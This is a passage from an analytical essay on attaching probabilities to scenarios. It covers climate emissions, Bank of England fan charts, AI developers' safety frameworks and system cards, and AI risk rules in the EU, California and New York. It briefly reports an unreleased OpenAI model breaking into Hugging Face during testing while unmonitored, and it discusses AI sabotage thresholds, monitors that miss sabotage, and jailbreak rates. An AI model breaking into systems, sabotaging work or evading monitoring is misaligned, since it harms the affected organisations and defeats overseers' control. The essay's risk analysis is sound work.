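Opponents of probabilities dispute the third premise. They argue that authors have no expertise to offer, because nobody can estimate how likely a social or economic future is. Inventions and political leaders can change the course of events, and there may be no stable causes to model. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program replies that demographers and economists routinely publish probabilistic projections of population and economic growth. It concedes that forecasts of technological innovation are much weaker. It argues that weak knowledge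 calls for a wider range, although a range can become too wide to be useful.

Both sides can cite the record of energy forecasts. Morgan shows that past forecasts of American energy use in 2000 were poor. The US Energy Information Administration also repeatedly moved its forecast of when China's energy use would overtake America's to an earlier year, and it happened even sooner. Opponents of giving probabilities can conclude that any based on such forecasts would be worthless. Morgan instead proposes using the past errors to set the margins of error on new forecasts, at least for the next few decades. For longer periods he recommends simpler models, and for the longest, only limits based on physical principles.

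Opponents also object that nobody can define which futures a story about "high globalisation" covers. Emissions don't have this problem, because anyone can check whether they exceed a given amount. For stories with vaguer terms, the U.S. Climate Change Science Program suggests rougher judgements, such as "more likely" or "roughly equal".

Research on SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, tests whether scenarios can be given probabilities at all. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) describes a simple model of population, the economy and emissions, which researchers ran many times with different inputs. Under every set of assumptions they tried, only a small fraction of the runs had higher total emissions than SSP5-8.5. But they gave the next scenario down, SSP3-7.0, a higher probability than Hausfather and Peters had. The results leave out technologies that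 remove carbon dioxide from the air, and they depend on the level of climate policy the researchers assumed.

The two analyses both rated the highest scenario improbable but differed on the one below it. This is an argument for imprecise probabilities, which give a range or a limit instead of a single value. An author who can't defend "3%" may be able to defend "below 10%". Ha-Duong's possibility levels likewise give only an upper limit. For the payments company, "below 5%" would be enough to choose the maintenance contract over insurance, provided the chance is also above 0.4%. "Between 1% and 8%" would rightly leave the choice open, because the evidence doesn't settle it.

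Lempert and colleagues also worry that people take any published probability distribution for a true description of the future. They distinguish between two uses of probability. The first is to make a claim about the world, such as "A large warming is less likely than a small one", which can be wrong. The second is only to summarise calculations, as in "Policy A beats policy B if you give large warming more than even odds", which people can accept even if they disagree about the odds. An author with no basis for the first kind of statement can often still make the second.

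### Futures that depend on the reader

If a government reads that high emissions are likely and cuts them, the forecast fails because the government acted on it. Researchers call this reflexivity, and some opponents of giving scenarios probabilities think it makes probabilities meaningless for scenarios about human choices.

Conditional probabilities answer much of this objection. Power failures account for 0.9 percentage points of the payments company's 2% chance of a €10 million loss. If a second generator would prevent all of those losses, the analysts can give the manager two figures:

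- a 2% chance of the loss if she doesn't buy the generator
- a 1.1% chance if she does

They don't need to estimate how likely she is to buy it, because that is her decision. An investor in the same company does need that estimate. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that she will buy it, the probability relevant to him is 1.55%.

The U.S. Climate Change Science Program draws the same distinction between users of climate scenarios. A port manager has almost no influence on global emissions, so she can treat other people's climate policies as one more uncertainty. If she thinks rising damage would force governments to act, she can reasonably leave the highest emissions out of her plans. Officials deciding on those policies can't leave those emissions out, because they need to know what would happen if they did nothing. They would contradict themselves if they used a scenario that assumes strict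 policies to argue that strict policies are unnecessary.

The same mistake is possible with RCP8.5. It is unlikely partly because the energy sector has changed, and climate policy presumably caused some of those changes. A politician who cites the low likelihood as a reason to abolish the policies is arguing for removing part of what made it low. The relevant figure for that decision is the probability of very high emissions *without* the policies.

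Reflexivity, the effect of a forecast on the outcome it describes, is also no reason to prefer scenarios without probabilities. A frightening story without a number can change behaviour too, and its author often intends it to. A published probability can only defeat itself if it strongly influences readers who strongly influence the outcome. This may be true of scenarios written with a national government, but it is hardly true of a brochure about aftershocks.

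### Whether a number narrows attention

The remaining objection is that once one scenario is labelled 60%, people will plan for that one and forget the rest. Lempert and colleagues suggest that the effect starts with the analysts, who may concentrate on what they can measure well and overlook larger uncertainties if their job is to give decision-makers the most precise probabilities they can.

But people also narrow their attention when scenarios have no probabilities. The IPCC published six scenarios in 1992, and the U.S. Climate Change Science Program reports that nearly all later analyses used only one or two. Most analyses that used the next set chose two or three of its 40 scenarios. RCP8.5 attracted attention because it was extreme, not because anyone had given it a high probability. If it had been given a likelihood, readers could at least have known that it was at one edge of the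 range.

A low probability does not justify ignoring a severe outcome. Safety regulators and defence planners routinely prepare for events they judge to be much less than 1% likely. People who want scenarios to have probabilities can also study extreme ones. Schneider, in *The worst-case scenario*, explored what a world with 1,000 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide might look like.

The U.S. Climate Change Science Program worries that non-specialists might take a stated distribution as the true one, but also that they might think a set of unweighted scenarios covers everything that could happen. Some participants in the 2015 investment test made a similar mistake about the range even when the document stated a probability. It is still unclear which mistake is worse.

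### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England began using probabilities long before climate scientists did, and in 2024 an adviser told it to move away from them. Its forecasts showed the most likely path for growth or inflation, with a fan of shaded bands around it for the probabilities of other outcomes. For these paths, the Bank assumed that interest rates would follow market expectations or stay constant.

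In April 2024 the Bank of England (2024) published an independent review of its forecasting by Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* quotes his judgement that the Bank's fan charts have "weak conceptual foundations", receive little public attention and "should be eliminated". He recommended regularly publishing alternative scenarios instead, with more succinct summaries of the risks. The Bank committed the same day to acting on all 12 recommendations and promised an update on its plans by the end of the year. Economists' views varied. In a collection of responses from King's College London, Charles Goodhart's chapter is titled "The grass is always greener: farewell fan charts, welcome scenarios".

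According to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*, Bernanke argues in his review that the public would learn more from scenarios about the reasons for policy choices and about how well the Bank's plans would hold up in an uncertain economy. A scenario doesn't need a probability to do this. "If energy prices doubled, we would raise interest rates" explains how the Bank would react, however likely the price rise is. A fan chart can't explain that, because it shows a spread of results under a single assumption about interest rates, which the Bank controls.

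Scenarios without probabilities are less useful to people making plans. Suppose a builder is about to agree on a fixed price for two years of work, and will lose £40,000 if inflation is high. The customer will accept a clause that protects her from this loss in return for a £6,000 discount. On average, the clause is worth having if the chance of high inflation is above 15%. She can roughly estimate that chance from a fan chart for inflation, but not from a scenario that only describes what high inflation would be like.

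Low public attention is a reason to doubt that many builders used the charts this way, but it isn't evidence that those who did misunderstood them, or that readers will understand scenarios better. Bernanke's review didn't reject numbers altogether, since it recommends equipping the Bank's staff to identify and quantify risks to the forecast. The Bank could publish some of those estimates alongside its scenarios, so that builders get a likelihood as well as the explanation that other readers need.

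### When each argument holds

The U.S. Climate Change Science Program considers the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario consists mainly of one quantity, such as emissions, and weakest when it is a complex story. It also considers the number of readers important. A few decision-makers who work closely with a scenario team can question its assumptions and judge the likelihoods themselves, as Shell's managers could. A large audience that only reads the published report can't do this, and its members differ too much for the author to guess which threshold matters to each of them.

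| Situation | What the author can usefully state |
|---|---|
| The event happens repeatedly | A probability with a range, based on records |
| The event is rare or has never happened | A wide range or an upper limit, with the reasons for it |
| The outcome is outside the reader's control | The probability of the outcome |
| The reader's choice affects the outcome | A separate probability for each choice |
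| A few readers work with the author | The scenario alone, if they can question it and judge the likelihood themselves |
| Many different readers see only the document | At least a rough likelihood, or a statement that nobody has estimated one |

These situations often occur together, and they can support different decisions about whether to give probabilities. Aftershocks in New Zealand are the easy case, because they happen repeatedly, no reader can prevent them and the whole public needs to know about them. Global emissions are much harder, because the century will happen only once, some readers can change its course, and the readers range from treaty negotiators to port managers. An author could give the negotiators an upper limit on the chance of very high emissions under each policy they are considering. A port manager would also need to know how likely each policy is, which the negotiators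 may be very reluctant to estimate.

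## AI threat scenarios in safety frameworks and system cards

AI developers write mostly about harms that have never happened, such as a small group using an AI model to make a biological weapon. Like climate researchers, they have no past cases to count. They describe these risks in safety frameworks and system cards. Safety frameworks set out which capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. System cards report the tests, safeguards and risks of individual models.

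### What four developers publish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. It has four capability thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- being able to sabotage important work in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely
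- automating the work of large research teams, including research on AI itself

Each threshold comes with a few sentences about how the harm could arise, in effect a short scenario with no stated probability. Anthropic puts fuller threat models in separate Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months.

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) is its own policy on severe risks. The second framework, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets new laws in California and the EU, and describes the older policy as still the foundation of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company announced it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because the policy no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

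OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers of capability for each of three dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the middle tier for weapons, a model can give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI writes that it estimates the "severity and probability of harm" for all three dangers, yet the tiers contain no probabilities. OpenAI may not mean a numerical estimate, because it also writes that it uses the tiers to estimate risks.

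*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, for the organisation SaferAI. The table describes the versions of these two companies' frameworks that the paper assessed.

| Company | Threat scenarios | Capability thresholds | Words for the level of risk | Probabilities of harm |
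|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Short descriptions; fuller ones promised in Risk Reports | Four | "reliably low" | None |
| OpenAI (May 2026) | Examples of what a model could do in each tier | Three tiers for each of three dangers | "acceptable levels" | None in the tiers |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | No concrete scenarios | "Critical Capability Levels" | "heightened risk of severe harm" | None |
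| Meta (2025) | At least one for each catastrophic outcome | Tiers such as "High" and "Critical" | "moderate levels" | None |

Meta's scenarios are the most developed of the four. In one, an AI system breaks into a company's network without human help, even though the company has installed every security update and follows best practice. The system finds sensitive data, gains wider access, moves from machine to machine, then holds the company to ransom or steals its most valuable secrets. It does this very quickly, or for much less than criminals charge for the same service. According to Meta, the ability to solve complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional would make this possible.

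This scenario is clearer than most published ones about the class of events it represents. It specifies how well protected the victim is, how much of the attack is automated and roughly what the attack costs, so two analysts could largely agree on whether a real attack belonged to the class. They would still have to estimate for themselves how likely such an attack is.

### What the 2025 assessment found

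Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. The criteria came from a proposal by one of them to apply the risk management of industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. On risk modelling, which means working out how a danger could lead to harm, Meta scored 41%, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten scored between 4% and 29%. xAI's framework divides the use of AI to design a biological or chemical weapon into five steps.

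None of the 12 companies published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Cohere came closest by rating the likelihood and severity of various harms from "low" to "very high", but it did not connect the ratings to scenarios. NVIDIA defined risk as likelihood multiplied by severity and by "observability", but did not apply this formula to scenarios either.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a high score shows that a framework mentions the right things, not that the company handles them well, so Meta's 41% is no evidence that its scenarios are realistic. Scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues rated Meta above Google DeepMind overall (21% against 20%), while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Stelling study looked only at frameworks, and Meta's gained marks for its explicit risk modelling.

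Some of these findings are out of date. The assessment used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since completely rewritten, and it predates OpenAI's second framework.

| Finding in 2025 | What the newer documents contain | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Only Google DeepMind covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research | OpenAI now covers all four, though it has no tiers for manipulation | No |
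| Anthropic does not mention outside checks of its risk models for its main dangers | Outside reviewers may now judge its risk assessments, but the review is compulsory only in some cases | Partly |
| No company gives probability or severity scores for its risk models | Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's tiers give none | Yes, for these two |
| No company states how probable a severe harm it would accept | OpenAI defines a severe harm, for example as more than 50 deaths in one incident, but gives no acceptable probability | Yes, for these two |

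The third row could change without any change to Anthropic's policy. Anthropic now promises that its Risk Reports will analyse the risk remaining from each threat after safeguards, and will assess the overall risk. It could express both in numbers, but the policy doesn't require it to.

### Why a threshold is not a risk estimate

A capability threshold describes what a model could help someone do. To get from there to the chance of harm, a reader needs several more pieces of information:

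1. The model can help an actor carry out an attack. This is the part that the threshold covers.
2. A certain number of actors try each year.
3. Some of them get the model's help despite the safeguards.
4. Some of those succeed, including a few who would have succeeded without help.
5. Each successful attack does a certain amount of damage.

Suppose N actors try each year and a share q of them get the model's help, while the rest carry on without it. If an attempt succeeds with probability p₁ with help and p₀ without, then

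extra successful attacks per year = N × q × (p₁ − p₀)

A threshold such as "can significantly help beginners" concerns only the last term, the difference between p₁ and p₀. In every row of the invented example below, the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, so it crosses the same threshold.

| Attempts per year | Share who get help despite safeguards | Extra successful attacks per year |
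|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 10 |

The top row means one extra attack in a hundred years, and the bottom row means ten every year. Someone who knows only that the model has crossed the threshold can't tell which row is accurate.

The model may also change the number of attempts. OpenAI includes "lowering the barriers to entry" in its definitions of cyber and weapons risks, and an attack that looks easier will presumably tempt more people. If the model in the top row also doubles attempts from 10 to 20 a year, successful attacks rise from 0.1 to 0.22 a year. The model then adds 0.12 successful attacks a year instead of 0.01, and most of the increase comes from attempts by people who never get any help.

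Companies provided little information on these missing terms in 2025. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on tracking dangers outside the model, such as attackers' skills. None of the 12 set a measurable standard for how often safeguards against misuse may fail, such as a 1% limit on successful jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).

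Crossing a threshold can lower the risk, because it triggers stronger safeguards. For example, a model just below the threshold might raise attackers' chance of success from 1% to 2.8% and have light safeguards that let half of them through. With ten attempts a year, it would cause 0.09 extra successful attacks a year. A model just above the threshold might raise the chance to 3% but let only 5% of attackers through, so it would cause 0.01. A reader who takes "crossed the threshold" to mean "more dangerous to the public" would wrongly think the second model is riskier.

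A capability threshold is a reasonable trigger for strengthening safeguards. A developer can test what its model does but can't count the people planning attacks, and it has to decide when to act without that number. However, the threshold is a poor basis for judging whether those safeguards are good enough, since that depends on how many people will try to get past them.

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by AI systems also lacks a probability. The threshold is met if it is "plausible" that widely trusted systems could, if directed towards this goal, carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. To turn this into a probability, a reader would need to know how often a system would attempt sabotage, how often monitoring would miss it, and how likely the catastrophe was to begin with. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind called its thresholds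 for this danger exploratory and set no acceptable level of risk for them.

Some thresholds contain precise numbers, which can make them look like risk estimates. One OpenAI threshold describes AI that produces a new generation of models five times as fast as in 2024. Anthropic considers its research threshold crossed if, among other conditions, AI progress doubles in speed. Anthropic explains that if computing power and better methods together normally made AI development 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the speed would make it about 81 times as effective (9 × 9). These figures measure the speed of research, not the chance that faster research would harm anyone.

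### "Cannot rule out"

Developers also make statements about particular models, in system cards and in separate announcements. Readers can misread three common kinds of statement, each in a different way. The predictions below are inferences from experiments on weather, investments, medicine and intelligence reports, none of which tested readers of a safety framework or system card.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches the "Critical" level of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

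The sentence reports the state of OpenAI's evidence about what Astra could do. It gives no probability that Astra had reached the level, and it doesn't address how likely anyone was to use it for an attack. Under a cautious rule for such cases, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't show that they hadn't.

When a developer "cannot rule out" that a model is at the critical level, the probability that it is depends partly on how often the test clears models below that level. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 20 are at the critical level, and no test clears any of those 20 by mistake. A strong test clears 76 of the other 80, leaving 24 models that the developer can't rule out, of which 20, or 83%, are critical. A weak test clears only 8 of the 80, leaving 92 models that the developer would describe in the same words, though only 22% of them are critical.

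OpenAI notes that some of its evaluations can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that a high score doesn't prove the model is above it. To decide that, the company also draws on evidence such as consultations with experts and more expensive outside tests. Gathering more evidence on Astra took 25 days, and on 1 September OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the critical threshold. We can't estimate from one case how often a company that "cannot rule out" that a model meets a threshold later concludes that it does.

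The experiments suggest that people may interpret "cannot rule out" in the August statement as they interpret "possible", and put the chance near 50% whatever the evidence. But none of the experiments tested "cannot rule out", which, unlike "possible", is a double negative.

Readers may also attach the uncertainty to the wrong event, as they do when they take a 30% chance of rain to mean rain for 30% of the day. They could read "we cannot rule out that Astra has these capabilities" as "we cannot rule out a critical cyberattack". This misreading was easier to make because another of OpenAI's unreleased models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI added a sentence clarifying that Astra had played no part in that attack.

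### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) use the phrases "very low" and "low" for risk, which are verbal probabilities or close to them. The company's policy requires it to assess the remaining risk but contains no scale that ties such words to numbers. Readers therefore have to choose their own definition unless a card gives one.

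Readers will probably assign widely different numbers to "very low", as people did in the experiments with other words for small probabilities. One reader may take it to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000, a thousandfold difference that matters greatly when the event is a catastrophe. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons concerns events at least as harmful as COVID-19, so a 1% chance of one would be alarming.

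Some readers may take "low" to mean "none", as some people apparently did with default risk in the EU's 2015 investment test. How people read the word may depend on what they are doing. Someone asked for a percentage may write 15%, while someone deciding whether to worry about the model may stop thinking about it.

The word "risk" is also ambiguous, since it can cover severity as well as likelihood. Suppose one card calls the risk from a model "very low" and the next calls the risk from its successor "low". The new model might be more likely to cause the same harm, or equally likely to cause a worse one. The company might also have learnt that its earlier safeguards were weaker than it thought. Readers can't tell from the change in wording which explanation is right, or whether the increase is small or hundredfold.

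Readers also need to know the period a stated probability covers, since an independent risk of 0.1% every three months sounds negligible but adds up to about 4% over ten years.

Readers also cannot always tell what a developer is comparing a risk with. Anthropic distinguishes between the absolute risk its models pose and their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what other companies' models already pose. If five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully call its marginal risk low because attackers could use another company's model, but the total risk could still be high. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. This would keep readers from mistaking a low marginal risk for a low total risk, if they can tell which one a sentence refers to.

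A system card could use the phrase "very low (less than 1 in 10,000 over the next year)" rather than define "very low" in a glossary. The number in brackets would probably help readers more, as it did for readers of intelligence forecasts. System cards are long, so readers could easily miss a definition in an appendix.

### Percentages from tests

System cards also contain many percentages, such as how often a model solves hacking tasks or refuses dangerous requests. These are rates under test conditions, and each provides at most one term in the formula for attacks.

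A laboratory trial published in 2026 shows how much such a rate can differ from the chance of harm. It compared beginners who could use AI models from mid-2025 with beginners who had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all the laboratory tasks, versus 6.6% in the internet-only group.

The 5.2% is a share of trial participants. People who misread the reference class could take it as the chance that a beginner with a chatbot will make a weapon, or even as the chance of an attack. But an attacker may have more time, money or determination than a trial volunteer, or may lack a laboratory, and completing the tasks is only part of making and using a weapon.

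Many readers will probably also misread the second figure as showing that AI made the beginners worse, because people judge a percentage by the one beside it. Putting the two rates into the formula gives p₁ − p₀ = −1.4 percentage points, which would mean that AI *prevents* attacks. But rates this low depend on very few people. If each group had about 75 members, 5.2% would be four people and 6.6% would be five. The results would then roughly fit anything from AI lowering the success rate by 9 points to AI raising it by 6, which would nearly double it. The trial therefore can't show that the models gave no help, and it provides no direct evidence about the more capable models of late 2026.

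If a system card reports that 1% of harmful requests got past a model's safeguards, the share of attackers who will get through depends on why those requests succeeded. If each request has an independent 1% chance, an attacker will usually need many attempts. But if all the successes came from a single trick that always works, anyone who learns it will get through. Reporting how many testers got through, and how long it took them, would help readers tell these cases apart.

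### Why developers withhold probabilities, and the replies

Developers can point to weak evidence. Cohere left out some dangers, including self-replicating AI, because studies of their likelihood were limited in "methodological maturity and transparency", as quoted by Stelling and colleagues. A company will also struggle to estimate what test results would lead to if it can't yet name the tests, and Anthropic writes that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

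OpenAI's experience with the model that broke into Hugging Face supports this argument. According to Constantin, nobody was monitoring the model, because the company had underestimated what it could do. Any probability the company had published beforehand would likely have been much too low.

But weak evidence is a reason to give a wide range or an upper limit, as in the climate debate, rather than no estimate. Developers have to judge the risk anyway. OpenAI writes that it won't release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and that it considers both the scale and the probability of harm. It may have no exact figure in mind and, like the manager choosing a maintenance contract, may only need to know whether the risk is above or below a limit. It could then publish that limit, for example by saying it would not release a model if it put the annual chance of more than 50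 deaths above 1 in 1,000.

Developers could also start with probabilities they can check soon. Scoring a forecast of a rare catastrophe takes a very long time, but the question of whether Astra was at the critical level took less than a month to settle. If OpenAI had put the chance at 70% on 7 August, its Brier penalty, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, would have been 0.09. After a few dozen such forecasts, readers would know how far to trust the company's judgement about capabilities, though they would still know little about its ability to predict attacks.

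Security is a stronger reason for withholding some information. Anthropic reserves the right to remove material from its public Risk Reports if someone could use it to cause harm, and a detailed account of how to make a weapon clearly qualifies. A single overall probability helps an attacker much less than a scenario does. Meta's framework nevertheless included scenarios and left out probabilities, the opposite of what one would expect if security were the only concern.

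The figures that go into an overall probability are more sensitive than the total, because an attacker who learns that one safeguard fails ten times as often as another knows where to start. A company could publish the total and show the component figures only to outside reviewers. Anthropic's policy already has a suitable procedure, in which reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed and comment publicly on its reasoning and on whether the cuts were justified. The company has to use this procedure only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the cuts are so large that outsiders can't judge the conclusions. It must also arrange a review if the trust that helps to oversee the company asks for one, but that review may be private.

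Companies may also fear legal liability. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can expose a company to legal claims, and note that California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. They argue that this exposure is part of the purpose of frameworks, which exist to make companies accountable.

That reply works well for promises, but a company that puts a risk at 1% has not promised that the harm won't happen. Its lawyers may still worry that, after an accident, a court will treat the 1% as proof that the company knew about the danger. A published threat scenario creates much the same problem, since it also shows that the company had thought of the harm. The number adds evidence of how seriously the company took the danger, which could hurt a careless company and help a careful one.

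Fining companies for breaking specific commitments can encourage them to make vague ones. A company that promises to keep successful jailbreaks below 1% can clearly fail, but it could nearly always argue that it had kept a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. As long as precision is voluntary, a company that makes specific commitments takes on a risk that its vaguer competitors avoid.

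## How regulators, officials and the public read AI risk information

The EU and California now expect the largest AI developers to assess severe risks and report on them, and New York will do the same from January 2027. None of these rules requires a numerical probability, so a report may give officials a percentage, a word such as "unlikely" or no estimate of likelihood.

### What the EU code accepts

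Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks specific to what such models can do. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out these steps for companies that sign it:

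1. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. Develop scenarios for each risk.
3. Model the risk, building on those scenarios.
4. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

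The code's glossary defines a risk scenario only as one in which the risk "might materialise". The company chooses how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. Both choices could affect how likely officials think the harm is, if they react like the people in the experiments on listed outcomes and added causes.

Companies can express the estimate in words, numbers or a mixture of the two. Samwald and colleagues give three examples.

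| Form of estimate | Example in the code | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score in words | "moderate" or "critical" | How much of the score reflects probability and how much reflects severity |
| Matrix in words | "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" | How wide a range of probabilities "unlikely" covers |
| Matrix in numbers | "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage" | The period, unless the company adds it |

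An official who reads "unlikely" has to guess what probability it means, as people did in the earlier experiments, but she has much more information than they had. The company must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains its assumptions, describes the results of its risk modelling and justifies its estimates. For each relevant test of the model, the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The official can therefore check whether the evidence supports the word "unlikely", although nobody has tested how well officials do this.

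The code comes closer to requiring numbers on timing. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The forecast dates may arrive within months or a few years, so the AI Office could learn which companies forecast their own progress well.

The probability estimate need not affect the final step, when a company decides whether the risk is acceptable. Companies define their risk tiers by what a model can do, and adding estimates of risk is optional. A company could therefore estimate the probability of a cyberattack, then judge the risk acceptable using tiers that don't include it. The company would still have to justify how those tiers keep the risk acceptable, and an official reviewing that justification could ask what the estimate was for.

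### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is more exact about the size of a harm than about its likelihood. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Only the words "foreseeable" and "material" concern likelihood, so one company might consider a 1 in 10,000 chance of more than 50 deaths material, while another might leave it out.

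A California bill requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the results, whenever they release a new frontier model. They can put this in a system card. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so a company could presumably comply by calling the risk "very low".

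The same companies must summarise any assessment of the risks of using their models internally and send the summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so the officials know about risks that the public doesn't. But like the public, they receive a summary, which may not include a probability.

SB 53 is also relevant to companies' fear that a published estimate could hurt them in court. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest estimate of 1% wouldn't break this rule merely because the harm later occurred. A misleading number would be easier to expose than a misleading word. A company that publishes 0.1% while its own analysts believe 5% has clearly misled people, but it could try to defend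 the word "low" whether they believed 0.1% or 5%. But the exemption applies only to this rule, so someone suing for damages might still cite the estimate.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They must also send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments every three months, unless the state accepts another schedule, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California has the same duty, and in both states a summary in words would seem to be enough.

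That could change, because New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services that can adopt further rules, according to IRMI, and might use them to ask for probabilities in a standard form. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate would go further by requiring the office to set, by July 2028, minimum standards that prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Officials would struggle to decide which levels are unreasonable if companies reported risk only in words.

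Both states also require reports of serious incidents. California generally allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In time, these reports could supply some of the past cases that analysts of AI risk now lack. But to estimate how often attempted attacks succeed, analysts would also need to know the number of attempts. Ten incidents would imply a success rate of 1% if there were a thousand attempts, but only 0.001% if there were a million.

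### Putting numbers on a threat scenario

Companies that want to give officials a number need a way to calculate it. In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, proposed one for SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment of 12 companies' frameworks. It produces statements of the form "an X% chance of more than $Y in damage a year". They developed it for cyberattacks and hope to extend it to the code's other three compulsory risks. It has six steps:

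1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Split the chance of success further into the steps of the attack.
3. Estimate each of these figures for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying heavily on historical records.
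4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI models can do, that resemble the steps of the attack.
5. Ask experts how the figures would change if attackers had a model that could pass tests up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine all the estimates, including their uncertainty.

In the fifth step, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if its model can reliably solve coding task X but nothing harder. She gives the lowest and highest plausible values, her best guess, and her confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and then revise them. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

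The arithmetic is simple when all the figures are known. Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a year using a model, and its help raises their chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. Then

extra successful attacks per year = 200 × (0.015 − 0.01) = 1

But the experts may think the number of attempts could be anywhere from 50 to 800. The model would then cause between 0.25 and 4 extra attacks a year. If those attacks happen independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 22% at the low end and 98% at the high end.

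The increase in the chance of success is uncertain too. The table combines three values for each figure.

| Attempts per year | Success rises by 0.25 points | Success rises by 0.5 points | Success rises by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 800 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, the median is still one extra attack a year, but the average is about two because the highest values pull it up. A company that reported only the central case would understate the expected number of extra attacks by about half. Murray and colleagues use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each figure and calculates the result. Officials can use the resulting distribution to find the median, the average or the chance of more than four extra attacks.

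Officials who don't trust such exact figures can use broad ranges instead. Murray and colleagues describe another group's method that sorts likelihoods into wide bands, which together span many orders of magnitude. A range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000" is still far more informative than the word "unlikely".

### Can anyone trust the result?

Multiplying probabilities can give a badly wrong answer when the steps of an attack depend on one another. Suppose an attack has three steps. Half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the other half succeed only 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, so an analyst who treats the steps as independent gets 0.5³, or 12.5%. The true figure is about 36%, because an attacker who gets through the first step is probably skilled and will probably get through the others.

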